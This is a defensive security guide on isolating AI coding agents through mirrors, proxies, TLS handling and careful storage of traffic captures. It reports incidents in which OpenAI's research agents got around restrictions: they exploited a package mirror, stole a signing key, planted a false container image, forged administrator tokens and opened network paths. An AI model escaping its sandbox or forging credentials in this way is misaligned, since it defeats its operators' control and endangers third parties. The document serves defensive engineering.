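Monitoring of the model's internal use showed that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed for its task, or when an outage or a bug had blocked it. This matches OpenAI's experience. A package mirror that is often down or incomplete may therefore give agents a reason to attack it, so reliability matters when choosing among the stricter designs below.

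### Building a safer package mirror

The safest mirror contains everything the job needs before the agent starts, accepts no changes from the guest, and cannot connect to anything else. It is also the least convenient. Less strict measures block different paths, and some are much easier to implement than others.

| Measure | Arrow it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the mirror in advance and make it read-only | From one guest to another, through stored files | Someone has to predict which packages the job needs |
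| Do not fetch on demand | From the mirror to outside registries, while its software works as intended | A missing package holds up the job |
| Give each run its own credential | From a stolen credential to other runs' access | A service has to issue and cancel the credentials, and that service needs protection too |
| Give each run, or each group of runs, its own mirror | From one run to another, even after a takeover | More memory, storage and maintenance |
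| Block the mirror's machine from the internet | From the mirror to everything outside, even after a takeover | Packages have to arrive by another route, with some delay |

The first two measures belong together, because a mirror that fetches on demand is never fully read-only. When a guest requests something the mirror does not have, the mirror may record the request or its result where other guests can see it. Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating this way by requesting pages with invented names, which stayed in the mirror's cache for others to read. Disabling uploads alone would not have stopped this.

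Each run should have its own read-only credential that expires when the run ends. This would not have stopped an agent from exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's mirror, since every agent would still have had a valid login. The main benefit is that responders can see which run made a request and cut off only that run. It is essential to remove anonymous access when introducing these credentials.

The last measure would have helped most at OpenAI. It requires two machines, an importer and a mirror. The importer has internet access and downloads packages from a list that a person has approved. If a file's checksum matches the one on the list, the importer copies the file to the mirror. The mirror hands out files and opens no connections of its own. A firewall on a different machine blocks outgoing connections from the mirror, so an agent that takes over the mirror cannot change the rule. The guest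 has no route to the importer, and in the graph its path ends at the mirror.

The mirror should also serve packages without unpacking them. On 13 July, agents had OpenAI's mirror fetch a package they had prepared outside, and a flaw in how it unpacked Ruby packages let them run code on it and take its signing key. A server that only delivers files does not need the software that contained this flaw. The importer may still need to open packages to inspect them, so it should hold no keys to other systems, and the operator should be able to rebuild it quickly.

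These measures limit what an agent can reach, but they do not make the packages safe. If someone approves a harmful version, the importer will copy it and the agent will install it. Waiting a few days before importing new releases gives others time to notice a malicious one, but it also delays security fixes, so the operator needs a faster procedure for urgent updates.

### A mirror for one library upgrade

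The developer with the example agent can do this without a server by putting the packages in a folder shared read-only with the guest and having Python's installer use that folder instead of PyPI. A folder makes no requests, so the only connection it adds is the sharing mechanism itself.

It is hard to predict which packages the agent will need. An upgrade may require different versions of other libraries, and the agent discovers which ones by running the tests. The developer can allow for this by storing several versions of each package. For a project with 40 dependencies, five recent versions of each at an average of 5 MB take up 1 GB, which is a small amount of storage to give up for closing the route to the registry. The developer should download prebuilt packages, because preparing a package from source can run its code on the machine that downloads it.

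If a version is still missing, the agent can report it like any other blocked request, and the developer can add it for another run. The job may then take two nights instead of one. That delay is usually acceptable for a library upgrade, but it may not be for a team that tries out new packages all day. Such a team could instead allow read requests to the registry through the proxy, as in the narrower rules described earlier, and accept the risk that the proxy becomes a way out of the sandbox.

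The proxy belongs in the graph in any case. It has to reach the model's API and GitHub, so the operator can't cut it off from the internet as they can a mirror. But they can put a second filter behind it, on another machine, that permits only those destinations. An agent that took over the proxy would still have to get past this filter to reach an arbitrary website. Someone must keep the two sets of rules consistent, though, and large services change their network addresses often. The second filter also doesn't block indirect paths inside GitHub, so the limits on the repository and its key still matter.

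### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all its research containers into microVMs and at first denied them any outbound access. It blocked their access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from that environment. It also cut the private links to the web cache and blocked new load balancers that accept traffic from the internet.

The last of these steps responds to what the agents had done the day before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They used credentials they found there to create public load balancers that could have let internet traffic into the research environment. The agents were adding connections to the network, and a graph of the network is reliable only if the systems in it cannot change its connections. OpenAI therefore now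 also uses controls designed to stop a compromised service from creating a new way out.

OpenAI's longer-term rules bar high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, whether directly or through another service. These workloads may use only a cached copy of internet content, and only for specific workflows. Other research workloads can have pages fetched live with case-by-case approval. OpenAI filters network traffic at the sandbox and, independently, at the cluster. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and is building tools that use its own models to search for remaining gaps.

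These changes address the main cause, because a flaw in one supporting service should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet. The cached content deserves the closest attention, since agents wrote to Hugging Face through the old web cache in May. A cache that serves only stored copies cannot pass on a write, but one that fetches pages live can, unless it refuses every request that carries a login or changes something. OpenAI does not say whether the new service refuses such requests.

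The company has also not given a figure for how much the restrictions slow its research. It said in July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and approvals for live fetching will keep taking researchers' time. Operators who copy the design can reduce the delays by checking what their jobs request. If most jobs install the same few hundred packages, a prefilled mirror will slow down very few of them, and the exceptions can go through the importer.

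## When the proxy and the destination read a request differently

An operator can write narrow rules, cut the indirect paths and still lose data if the proxy misreads a request. The proxy checks the request against the policy and forwards it if it is allowed, and the destination then parses the same request and acts on it. If the two parse requests slightly differently, an agent can write one that the proxy accepts but that makes the destination do something the policy forbids.

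Claude Code had a flaw of this kind for more than five months. Its proxy checked only how a hostname ended, but the operating system stopped reading some names before the end. A sandboxed program could therefore give a name that the proxy accepted as part of an allowed domain, while the operating system connected to a server outside it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the flaw dated from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic says it shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before the researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the fixed version, so it is safest to run that version or a later one. He also objects that Anthropic gave the flaw no CVE and left it out of the release notes. Users could not have found the flaw by reviewing their allowlists, because the lists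 were correct.

### Where a request names its destination

When the example agent installs a package, the installer and the registry's server identify the destination in up to five places. The number of these the proxy can read depends partly on whether it terminates TLS.

| Where the name appears | What it contains | Proxy that only forwards TLS | Proxy that terminates TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The hostname, before any connection | Visible if the guest must use the operator's resolver | The same |
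| Connection request | The hostname and port, or only a network address if a firewall redirects the traffic | Visible | Visible |
| TLS server name | The hostname, in the first message of the encrypted connection | Normally visible | Visible |
| Server's certificate | The names the server can prove are its own | Visible in older versions of TLS, encrypted in TLS 1.3 | Visible, and the proxy must verify it |
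| Host header | The website that should answer the request | Encrypted | Visible, with the method, path and any key |

In an ordinary request these names agree, but the guest writes all of them except the one in the certificate and can make them differ. It can also ignore a certificate that doesn't match. A proxy that only forwards TLS therefore relies heavily on the destination the guest gives it.

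Vercel considered three simpler designs for its sandbox firewall before choosing to check the TLS server name. Filtering name lookups fails because a program can connect directly to an IP address. Filtering IP addresses is too coarse because one address can host many websites. An ordinary web proxy handles only web traffic, and programs have to be set up to use it. Vercel now redirects each connection to a firewall on the host, which checks the server name against domain rules and the address against separate address rules.

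Checking the server name works for most encrypted traffic, but not all programs start a connection with TLS. A Postgres database client normally exchanges a short unencrypted message with the server first, and Vercel had to add support for such databases after the firewall already worked for HTTPS. Each added protocol is another format the firewall has to read exactly as the server does.

In domain fronting, a request gives an allowed site as its TLS server name and a different site in its encrypted Host header. This can work because many websites share a hosting company's servers. Docker warns that domain fronting may get past its filter and calls the problem inherent to HTTPS proxying. That is true of a proxy that only forwards TLS, but one that terminates TLS can read both names and refuse the request if they differ. Some hosting companies also reject such requests, but an operator cannot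 count on all of them to do so.

### The certificate that got past Vercel's firewall

When Vercel introduced its filter, it said the firewall rejected unauthorised destinations before any data was sent. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR showed that data could leave while the guest was setting up a connection to an authorised destination.

A client can present a certificate too, to prove its identity to the server. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR's researchers designed a certificate that the sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server handled the certificate, it made a request that passed the data on to another server, which the researchers controlled. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its firewall allowed the traffic.

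The firewall and the approved server read the same destination name but handled the certificate differently. The firewall let it through as part of an allowed connection, while the server contacted another host when it checked the certificate. The flaw is therefore also an indirect path, which is easy to leave out of a network graph because few people realize that checking a certificate can make a server send requests.

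The flaw had no fix when AIR published its findings. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told the company it needed time and did not yet know how to solve the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. The flaw appears to have existed for a long time, and AIR has found no sign that anyone used it in an attack but cannot rule it out.

Hoffman calls the leak very hard to patch, which is plausible because Vercel does not control the approved servers, its firewall passes ordinary allowed connections through without decrypting them, and TLS 1.3 encrypts the client's certificate. Terminating TLS at the proxy should stop the leak through an approved host, because the proxy then opens its own connection to the host without the guest's certificate. The proxy must not ask the guest for a certificate, or it could make the unwanted request itself. Vercel already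 terminates TLS for domains where a customer has set up credential injection or request forwarding, so a customer may be able to protect some hosts this way. This flaw could have leaked source code, but not keys that the firewall injects, because those never enter the guest.

Hoffman compares the risk to small versions of the Hugging Face incident. The comparison goes too far, because AIR demonstrated a way to send data out, whereas in that incident OpenAI's agents took over another company's servers. One leaked key could still be the first step towards such an attack.

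### The package mirror that stored an image under the wrong name

The agents that used OpenAI's package mirror to reach the internet also tried to plant software in the mirror. On 9 July 2026, an agent in one evaluation run began trying to take control of its target container by replacing the image from which the container would start.

The mirror, Artifactory, kept copies of container images from outside registries. For each request, it determined which image to fetch from the outside registry and where to store the copy in its cache. OpenAI found that Artifactory could interpret the same request differently for these two steps. It fetched an image that the agents had published and stored it under the name of a trusted image from the CyberGym benchmark. Anyone who then requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version.

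If OpenAI had started or restarted a suitable container while the false copy was in the cache, the container could have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the image. The attempt played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Both readings happened inside one product, so buying the proxy and the cache from the same vendor does not prevent mismatches. The software fix is to work out the image's name once and use that result for both the outside request and the cache location.

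JFrog published the flaw as CVE-2026-66384 on 12 August, 34 days after the agents began using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) reproduces the record, which credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI with the discovery, rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10 and lists versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 as fixed. JFrog's own list describes the effect as writing data outside the intended cache path, which does not make clear that one image could replace another. JFrog published 25 advisories that day and rated seven of them higher, so an administrator working through them in order of severity would have reached this one late. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) reports that by 28 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited, and that listing is a better guide to urgency than the severity score.

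Those two versions are no longer enough. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that could give an attacker administrator rights without a login. It is fixed in versions 7.146.38 and 7.161.20. JFrog's August advisories also include two high-severity flaws, CVE-2026-69105 and CVE-2026-69106, that could let an attacker put untrusted content or false package information in the cache. After updating, an operator should empty and refill the cache, because the update may not remove false copies already there.

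An operator can also protect the machine that downloads a container image by requesting the image by its digest, a long number calculated from its contents, instead of by name. If the mirror returns a different image, the digest does not match and the container software rejects it. Someone has to update the digest for every new version, but that is little work for an image that many jobs use.

### Twenty ways past one firewall

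Vercel had already paid for a determined search for requests that a firewall and the server behind it read differently. React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), disclosed in late 2025, was a flaw in React Server Components, software that prepares web pages on a server. It let an outsider run code on the server by sending it a request, and it had the highest possible severity score. Vercel's web application firewall, which inspects requests on their way to customers' sites, was supposed to block attacks until the customers updated.

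Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that the company offered $50,000 for each new way past its firewall. Vercel received 156 reports from 116 researchers, accepted 38 as valid and paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques. Positive Technologies' *Examples of bypassing the Vercel WAF via parser differential* (2026) attributes some techniques to differences in how the firewall and the application read a request. In those cases, the firewall stopped inspecting too early or failed to decode part of the request, while the application processed all of it.

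Vercel shipped 20 firewall updates in the first 48 hours and turned every validated report into an automated test. One update dealt with text that the application could decode more times than a firewall would. The firewall now keeps decoding until nothing is left to decode.

This firewall checks requests coming into servers, whereas a sandbox proxy checks outgoing ones, but both have to predict how another program will read what they pass on. The researchers found twenty techniques for getting past a filter aimed at a single known flaw, and they may not have found them all. They were motivated by a large reward, but an agent stuck on a task may search just as persistently.

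Vercel's other defence is less vulnerable to misreadings because it doesn't have to predict how the application will read a request. It runs inside the application and stops React from turning an attacker's text into code. Vercel says that this defence covers 96% of its traffic and that its logs show the firewall was highly effective, but those logs cannot show what happened in the other 4%.

The example agent can have a similar second defence if its GitHub key covers only one repository. GitHub applies that limit to its own reading of the request, so a misreading at the proxy cannot give the key access to another repository.

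### When an empty list opens the network

A sandbox can also apply its own policy incorrectly. Claude Code uses Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a library that restricts what a program can reach. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) explains that the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy contained no allowed domains. As a result, a program could have unrestricted network access when the user meant to block it all.

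Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. By then, the faulty setting had been in use for up to 37 days. The CVE followed on 4 December but named only the library. Guan points out that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists, so they had no way to learn that their sandbox had effectively been off.

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10. That seems low, because anyone who relied on the setting had no network boundary left. The low score and the lack of notice to Claude Code users are good reasons to test a boundary directly instead of waiting for an advisory.

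This mistake is easy to make in code because a program may treat both an empty list and a missing one as "no restrictions requested". An empty allowlist also leaves the network open on Docker's hosted platform, but that is documented behaviour, not a bug. Cloudflare's sandbox refuses all unlisted hosts once the operator has set an allowlist (Cloudflare, 2026). Operators should check whether an empty list counts as set.

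A spelling mistake in the policy can do similar damage if the proxy skips rules it cannot parse. A developer soon notices a skipped allow rule because it blocks something the job needs, but a skipped deny rule may leave a destination open while the job runs normally. A proxy should therefore refuse to start if any part of the policy is unreadable, and it should keep the last valid policy if an update fails while a job is running.

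Requiring an explicit word to open the network also helps. Vercel's `allow-all` and `deny-all` are hard to confuse, whereas empty brackets could mean either. E2B, which runs hosted sandboxes, keeps permission separate from credentials. A rule that adds a key to requests for a host does not give the sandbox access to that host. If the operator forgets to add a rule allowing the host, the request fails and the key is not sent.

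### Checking and sending the same request

The best defence against differing interpretations is for the proxy to read the request once and write a new one from the result. The destination then never receives the guest's original text. For a package download by the example agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. The proxy reads the hostname, converts it to one standard form and refuses it if it contains characters that do not belong in a hostname.
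2. It compares the whole name with the policy.
3. It looks up the address itself, refuses any internal address that the policy does not permit, and keeps the result.
4. It terminates TLS and checks that the TLS server name and the Host header both match the approved name.
5. It checks the method and path, and refuses the request if it contains two conflicting values for the same thing.
6. It connects to the address from step 3 and verifies that the server's certificate is valid for the approved name.
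7. It writes a new request from the values it has checked, adds the operator's key if one is needed, and sends it.

The proxy closes the connection if any step fails or if it cannot reach its policy. The guest must have no other route, or closing the connection would encourage the agent to bypass the proxy.

Step 3 prevents a less obvious disagreement, which arises when the answer to a name lookup changes, as it can within seconds. If the proxy looks up the name for its check and another component looks it up again to connect, the second answer may be an internal address that the proxy would have refused. Connecting to the address from the first lookup prevents this. It also stops the guest from stating an allowed name while sending its traffic to an address it chose.

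One connection can carry many requests, so the proxy has to repeat steps 4 and 5 for each one. It should pass redirects to the guest instead of following them itself, so that if a file has moved to another host, the guest makes a new request that goes through every check.

A proxy that refuses ambiguous requests will occasionally break a legitimate program, since some old software sends sloppy requests that servers accept. A developer can usually update such a program or add a narrow exception. If the proxy instead guesses how the server will interpret an ambiguous request, it takes a larger risk, because the agent can try again with small changes.

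Vercel can forward selected requests to a proxy run by the customer, so the customer can remove sensitive fields or apply its own rules. Anthropic lets users customise Claude Code's proxy. This gives the operator finer control, but a second proxy is one more program that has to interpret the request in the same way as the destination. It should also write a new request from what it has checked, instead of passing on the original text.

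None of these steps controls what an approved server does later, so OpenAI now monitors even its approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. Traffic volume is unlikely to reveal a stolen key, which takes up roughly a hundred bytes or less and would be hard to notice among ordinary package downloads. It is more likely to reveal an agent copying out a whole repository.

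### Whether the proxy should decrypt traffic

Several of these checks depend on TLS termination. Without it, the proxy cannot compare the Host header with the server name or write a new request. However, terminating TLS breaks some programs and lets a single program outside the guest read traffic meant only for the destination.

Programs break because the proxy has to present its own certificate instead of the server's. Sandbox0, a small sandbox vendor, lists two certificate problems among the cases its proxy does not support. One is certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only a particular certificate or issuer. The other is a language runtime that does not trust the proxy's certificate authority, which issues its certificates. E2B adds its authority to the sandbox's system-wide list of trusted authorities, but some Python and Java programs use their own list. The developer can usually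 fix this with a setting, but a pinned program has to be changed, or its traffic has to pass through undecrypted.

The proxy also becomes a more valuable target because it handles source code, prompts and keys in readable form. Any of this traffic that the operator stores can leak long after the job ends. The proxy also parses more complicated input from the agent than one that only forwards TLS, which gives the agent more code to attack. Because the guest sees only the proxy's certificate, only the proxy can check that it has reached the real server. If it skips that check, an attacker on the network between the proxy and the server can read and change all the traffic between them.

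Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to a guest that trusts the authority. If all sandboxes shared one authority, a single theft would put every customer at risk. Cloudflare therefore creates a separate temporary authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox. Vercel also gives each sandbox its own authority and discards it when the sandbox stops. An operator who builds a proxy should do the same and make sure that no other machine trusts these authorities.

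Vercel and E2B decrypt a connection only when a customer's rule requires it, much as Ghosh's proxy does. This breaks fewer programs, but for other connections they check only the host's name and address, and the AIR flaw shows that checking for a permitted name is not always enough.

For the example agent, decrypting everything is the better choice. Its policy lists three outside hosts for packages and the model, plus GitHub, and each needs a rule about methods or paths. The proxy's owner could already read most of the traffic, which consists of public packages, model calls and one repository. If a test tool uses certificate pinning, the developer can exempt its connections to one exact host from decryption, as long as strangers can't open accounts on that host.

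The guest may handle data that the proxy's operator is not supposed to read, such as patients' records on a server shared by several hospitals. In that case, the operator could leave the connection to each hospital's own server encrypted and restrict it to one address and port. The proxy then can't control what the agent sends there, so the hospital's server has to check every request itself.

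## Storing traffic captures without exposing secrets

Stored traffic can leak long after an agent's job has ended. In October 2026, an attacker took old recordings of coding agents' sessions and found working credentials in a few of them. The credentials let the attacker get into online services used by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, without having to break a sandbox.

### Why operators record traffic

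Traffic captures let a developer find the request that went wrong in a failed overnight job, and let an investigator see what the agent sent, and where, after an alarm. They also show a company which teams made the model calls it pays for. A customer may ask for them as proof that the agent touched only the agreed repository, and some companies keep them to train models.

A complete capture serves all these purposes, but a capture of a single library upgrade could contain the access tokens for GitHub and the model, cookies, the project's source code, contributors' names and email addresses, and every response. The model calls reveal the most, because an agent commonly sends the whole conversation so far with each call. If the agent reads a password in a configuration file after its 50th call and makes 300 calls in all, up to 250 stored requests contain that password.

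### Four levels of detail

| Record | What it contains | Question it can answer | What a thief could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection log | Time, guest, destination, port, amount of data and the proxy's decision | Did the agent contact this host? | Knowledge of which services the company uses |
| Request metadata | The method, path, status and size of each request as well | Which request failed, and how many calls did each team make? | Any secret that a program put in a web address |
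| Full requests and responses | All headers and bodies as well | What exactly did the agent send? | Keys, cookies, prompts, source code and personal data |
| Encrypted packets with their session keys | The raw network traffic and the keys that decrypt it | What did the agent send, and was the network at fault? | The same as a full capture, if the thief gets both parts |

Metadata can expose secrets too, because links to files in cloud storage often include a signature that works like a temporary password. A proxy that logs web addresses should drop everything after the question mark except parameters the operator knows are safe to keep.

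A packet recorder copies traffic while it is still encrypted. To read it later, an investigator needs the session keys, which the two ends agree on for each connection. Some programs can write these keys to a file. If an operator stores that file in the same folder as the recording, anyone who copies the folder can read the traffic. Keeping them apart is safer because a thief then needs access to both places. The operator can also make the whole recording unreadable by deleting only the small key file.

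Some sandbox products decide for the operator how much of each request to store. Capsem, which runs agents in Linux virtual machines, decrypts the guest's HTTPS traffic on the host and records every request in each session, according to Capsem's *Security Model*. The operator should find out which parts of a request such a product stores before running the first job in it.

### Recording before or after the key is added

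Credential injection keeps a real key out of the guest, but the key can still end up in traffic captures. Suppose the example agent's tests fail and it asks its model for help. The request leaves the guest with the test output in its body and a placeholder in its authentication header. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real key. A recorder can copy the request before or after that replacement.

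| | Recorded before injection | Recorded after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication header | Placeholder | Real key |
| Prompt and source code | In full | In full |
| Whose version of the request | What the guest asked for | What the proxy sent |
| What a thief can do | Read the prompt | Read the prompt and make calls with the key |

Recording before injection is the better default because it keeps the real key out of the capture. But the stored request may not match what the provider received, for example if the proxy rewrote it or failed to send it. The proxy can make up for this by logging the key's name, the host and the response status after injection. Ghosh's proxy logs the key's name and the host whenever a key is used, and also logs the path, status and size of each model call it reads.

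The same choice arises with packets. When a proxy terminates TLS, an operator who needs packets should record them on the guest's side, because the session keys for the proxy's connection to the provider can decrypt traffic that contains the real API key.

Responses can also contain secrets, because some services include the key they received in their error messages. On connections it decrypts, Ghosh's proxy searches responses for each registered key in five encodings and blanks out any matches before the response reaches the guest. This method cannot catch a token that the service has just created, because that token's value is not registered. A recorder should therefore omit cookie-setting headers and the bodies of login responses.

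An agent can still misuse a key it cannot read. Docker warns that an agent can affect the user through the network channels the user has allowed. The example agent could run up a large bill with the model key or push harmful code with the GitHub key. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a credential the company had given them. Besides the limits on repository and lifetime described earlier, a key should have a spending cap where the service offers one. It should also lack permission to create other keys, since the service would send the new key back to the guest.

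### What a month of captures is worth to a thief

Suppose a company runs 200 agent sessions a day, each making 400 authenticated requests, and records the requests after injecting the tokens. It stores 80,000 copies of tokens a day, or 2.4 million in 30 days. About 3,300 copies are usable at any time if tokens last an hour and the sessions are spread evenly over the day, but every stored copy is usable if tokens never expire.

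| Captures kept for | Copies stored | Usable if tokens last an hour | Usable if tokens never expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80,000 | About 3,300 | 80,000 |
| 7 days | 560,000 | About 3,300 | 560,000 |
| 30 days | 2,400,000 | About 3,300 | 2,400,000 |

If each session uses one token, the 2.4 million copies contain 6,000 different tokens, and a thief may need only one of them. The figure of 3,300 is an upper estimate, because many tokens are already partway through their one-hour lifetime when the proxy records them.

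If tokens expire within an hour, deleting captures sooner does not reduce the number of usable token copies, but it still protects the prompts and source code. Short-lived tokens help most against someone who steals a backup and reads it later. They help less against someone who can keep reading the store, because that person finds fresh tokens every hour. Recording traffic before the operator's keys are injected reduces the stored copies of those keys to zero in every row, but the captures still contain any secrets that the agent reads in files and repeats in its prompts.

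### Browser recordings at Okta

In 2023, attackers stole live session tokens from traffic captures stored by Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies. Okta's support staff routinely asked customers for HAR files, which record a browser's web traffic, to help reproduce problems. Okta (2023) acknowledged that these files can contain cookies and session tokens, which websites use to recognize a user who has already logged in. Anyone with a live session token can act as that user without a password.

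From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an attacker had access to support files associated with 134 Okta customers. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the attacker used tokens from HAR files to take over sessions at five of those customers. The attacker got in through a service account that could view and update support cases. An employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account, and Okta thinks the attacker most likely got the password from there or from the employee's own device.

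Okta logged the downloads, but its investigators missed them for 14 days. The system created a different kind of log entry when someone opened a file from its list of files instead of from a support case. The attacker used the list, and the investigators at first searched only the entries for cases. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the affected customers, gave them a suspicious network address. The day after Okta shut the account, it discovered that its logs were missing the attacker's final hours of activity. It then found more stolen files and had to revoke another set of tokens.

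Okta could revoke the tokens because it had issued them. It also added a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes, so a stolen token is harder to use from another network. Channel Futures' *Okta Confirms Breach of Support Case Management System* quotes Okta's advice that customers remove credentials, cookies and tokens from a HAR file before sharing it. This is sensible, but software that removes these secrets before the upload would be more reliable than a person who is busy troubleshooting.

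### Agent sessions at Cursor

The recorded sessions stolen from Cursor were in a read-only storage area that it shared with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that an attacker obtained the access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the sessions, which read-only access did not prevent. Most of the sessions dated from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.

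A small number of sessions contained credentials that Cursor had not redacted. Less than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed, but these let the attacker into some of the online services Cursor used. The attacker found archived source code, support emails, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials there, some of which users had sent to the support team. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received an altered copy in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

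The credentials were probably still valid because nobody had replaced them since the sessions. One-hour tokens from 2025 would have been useless to the attacker. Unlike Okta, Cursor had not issued all the exposed credentials, so it had to tell customers which keys to replace and ask other services to revoke the ones they had issued. It has since limited its own credentials to certain networks where possible.

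Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered one breach on 6 October and suffered another later that month through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The attackers took secrets, billing information and datasets. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes the effects on two other customers. The data exposed at Notion included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts.

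An operator who shares captures with a supplier should redact them first and accept the supplier's key only from the supplier's network addresses. If the supplier reports a breach, the operator should replace the key the same day, without waiting to learn whether the attacker took it.

### Copies at the model provider

The company that runs the model receives every prompt, including those the operator's recorder leaves out. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services to test what happens to them. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake credentials and addresses that exist nowhere else, so any attempt to use one shows that somebody has read the prompt.

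Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that three providers were breached, that prompts were stolen, and that some services ignored requests for zero data retention, a setting that should stop the provider from keeping the prompt. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that none of the three knew of the intruders until Dragos contacted them, and that resellers had also read prompts and passed them on. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 of its endpoints.

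The test shows that customers cannot rely on the setting everywhere, but it does not measure how common theft is. The results may differ when a customer contacts a provider directly instead of through a reseller.

TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* traces a leak at Together AI, which also runs models for others, to a coding agent that had put a credential in a repository anyone could read. With that credential, an outsider copied some of the prompts the company had stored in June and July, then tried out secrets that appeared in them. The credential for a capture store should therefore never be inside a sandbox.

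A storage bucket at the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, notes that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions read the files.

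The example agent's developer cannot inspect the model provider's storage, but can keep secrets out of the prompts by keeping them out of the guest. Ghosh's sandbox leaves common types of credential file out of the guest's copy of the project. It also does not start if any remaining file contains the value of a registered key.

### Logs that recorded more than intended

Some captures exist because of a programming mistake. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes model calls from many applications to many providers. It holds request headers in memory while it handles a call and is not supposed to log them. Customers can add their own checks, called guardrails, and LiteLLM logs each check's result. According to LiteLLM's incident report of 18 March 2026, if a guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM logged the headers too, including any API keys, in plain text.

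The keys could appear in the spending records that administrators use for billing, and in traces that LiteLLM sent to separate monitoring systems. Many more people may be able to read those systems than can log in to the gateway. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.82.3 and advised affected customers to replace any exposed keys. It lists the duration as unknown, so customers with such guardrails should check all the logs they have kept.

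Hermes, an open-source agent, had a similar problem with error reports. When a request failed, Hermes saved the entire request in a report, including the key in its header. Its export function left out files that obviously held secrets but included these reports, so a user who shared an exported profile could expose live keys. Foma (2026) found seven such reports on one computer, each with a live key. Hermes now masks the header before it writes a report.

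Foma put a fake key in an imitation report to test a separate tool that collects evidence from Hermes after an incident. The tool copied the key unchanged into its evidence file because it read the report directly, bypassing the export function's redaction. Foma argues that redaction has to happen at the moment of capture, before a key reaches the disk, because otherwise each new tool that reads the unredacted file needs its own redaction.

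### The signing key in OpenAI's cache

Readable storage can also expose secrets when nobody has recorded any traffic. The key that agents took from OpenAI's package mirror on 13 July 2026 could sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run with a different model found signing-key material in parts of the mirror's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The same parts of the cache also held code for forging tokens and the means to decrypt the key material.

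OpenAI says earlier agent activity had left this material behind. Because it was not a traffic capture, a better recording policy would not have prevented the problem. The new agents decrypted the key and made themselves an administrator token, which the mirror accepted. Axios also reports that the agents reused the material.

After a break-in, an operator has to search caches and shared folders, as well as the intended logs, for anything the intruder left. If a signing key has leaked, the operator must also replace it and make the service reject every token signed with the old one. Otherwise, anyone with the old key can make new administrator tokens, even after the intruders' accounts are deleted.

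### What to record and how to store it

By default, the proxy should write only a connection log and request metadata. Developers should have to enable the capture of full bodies for each session, giving a reason and an end time, so that it stops even if someone who turned it on to find a fault forgets to turn it off.

The proxy should redact secrets in memory, before it writes anything. Listing the fields to keep is safer than listing the fields to remove, since Hermes' export function failed because it removed only the files its developers had thought of. The proxy can search bodies for the values of the operator's own keys and for text that looks like a key, but it will still miss an ordinary password in a configuration file. If it misses one secret in every 10,000 requests, the 2.4 million requests in the earlier calculation will still contain 240 secrets.

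Redaction code can have bugs. Automated tests with malformed input found nine bugs in Ghosh's sandbox, three of which could leave all or part of a key in a response. In one case, the marker that replaced a key could combine with the surrounding text to form the key again. All nine have been fixed. Cursor has expanded its scanning of stored data for secrets. Scanning is a useful check on redaction and the only way to clean up old records, though it cannot undo a theft.

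Investigators sometimes need to know whether two requests used the same unknown token. The proxy can replace the token with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the token and a secret value that the proxy holds. Equal tokens produce equal fingerprints, and nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a long random token. A thief who had both the captures and the secret value could test guesses at a weak password, so the secret value should be kept outside the capture store.

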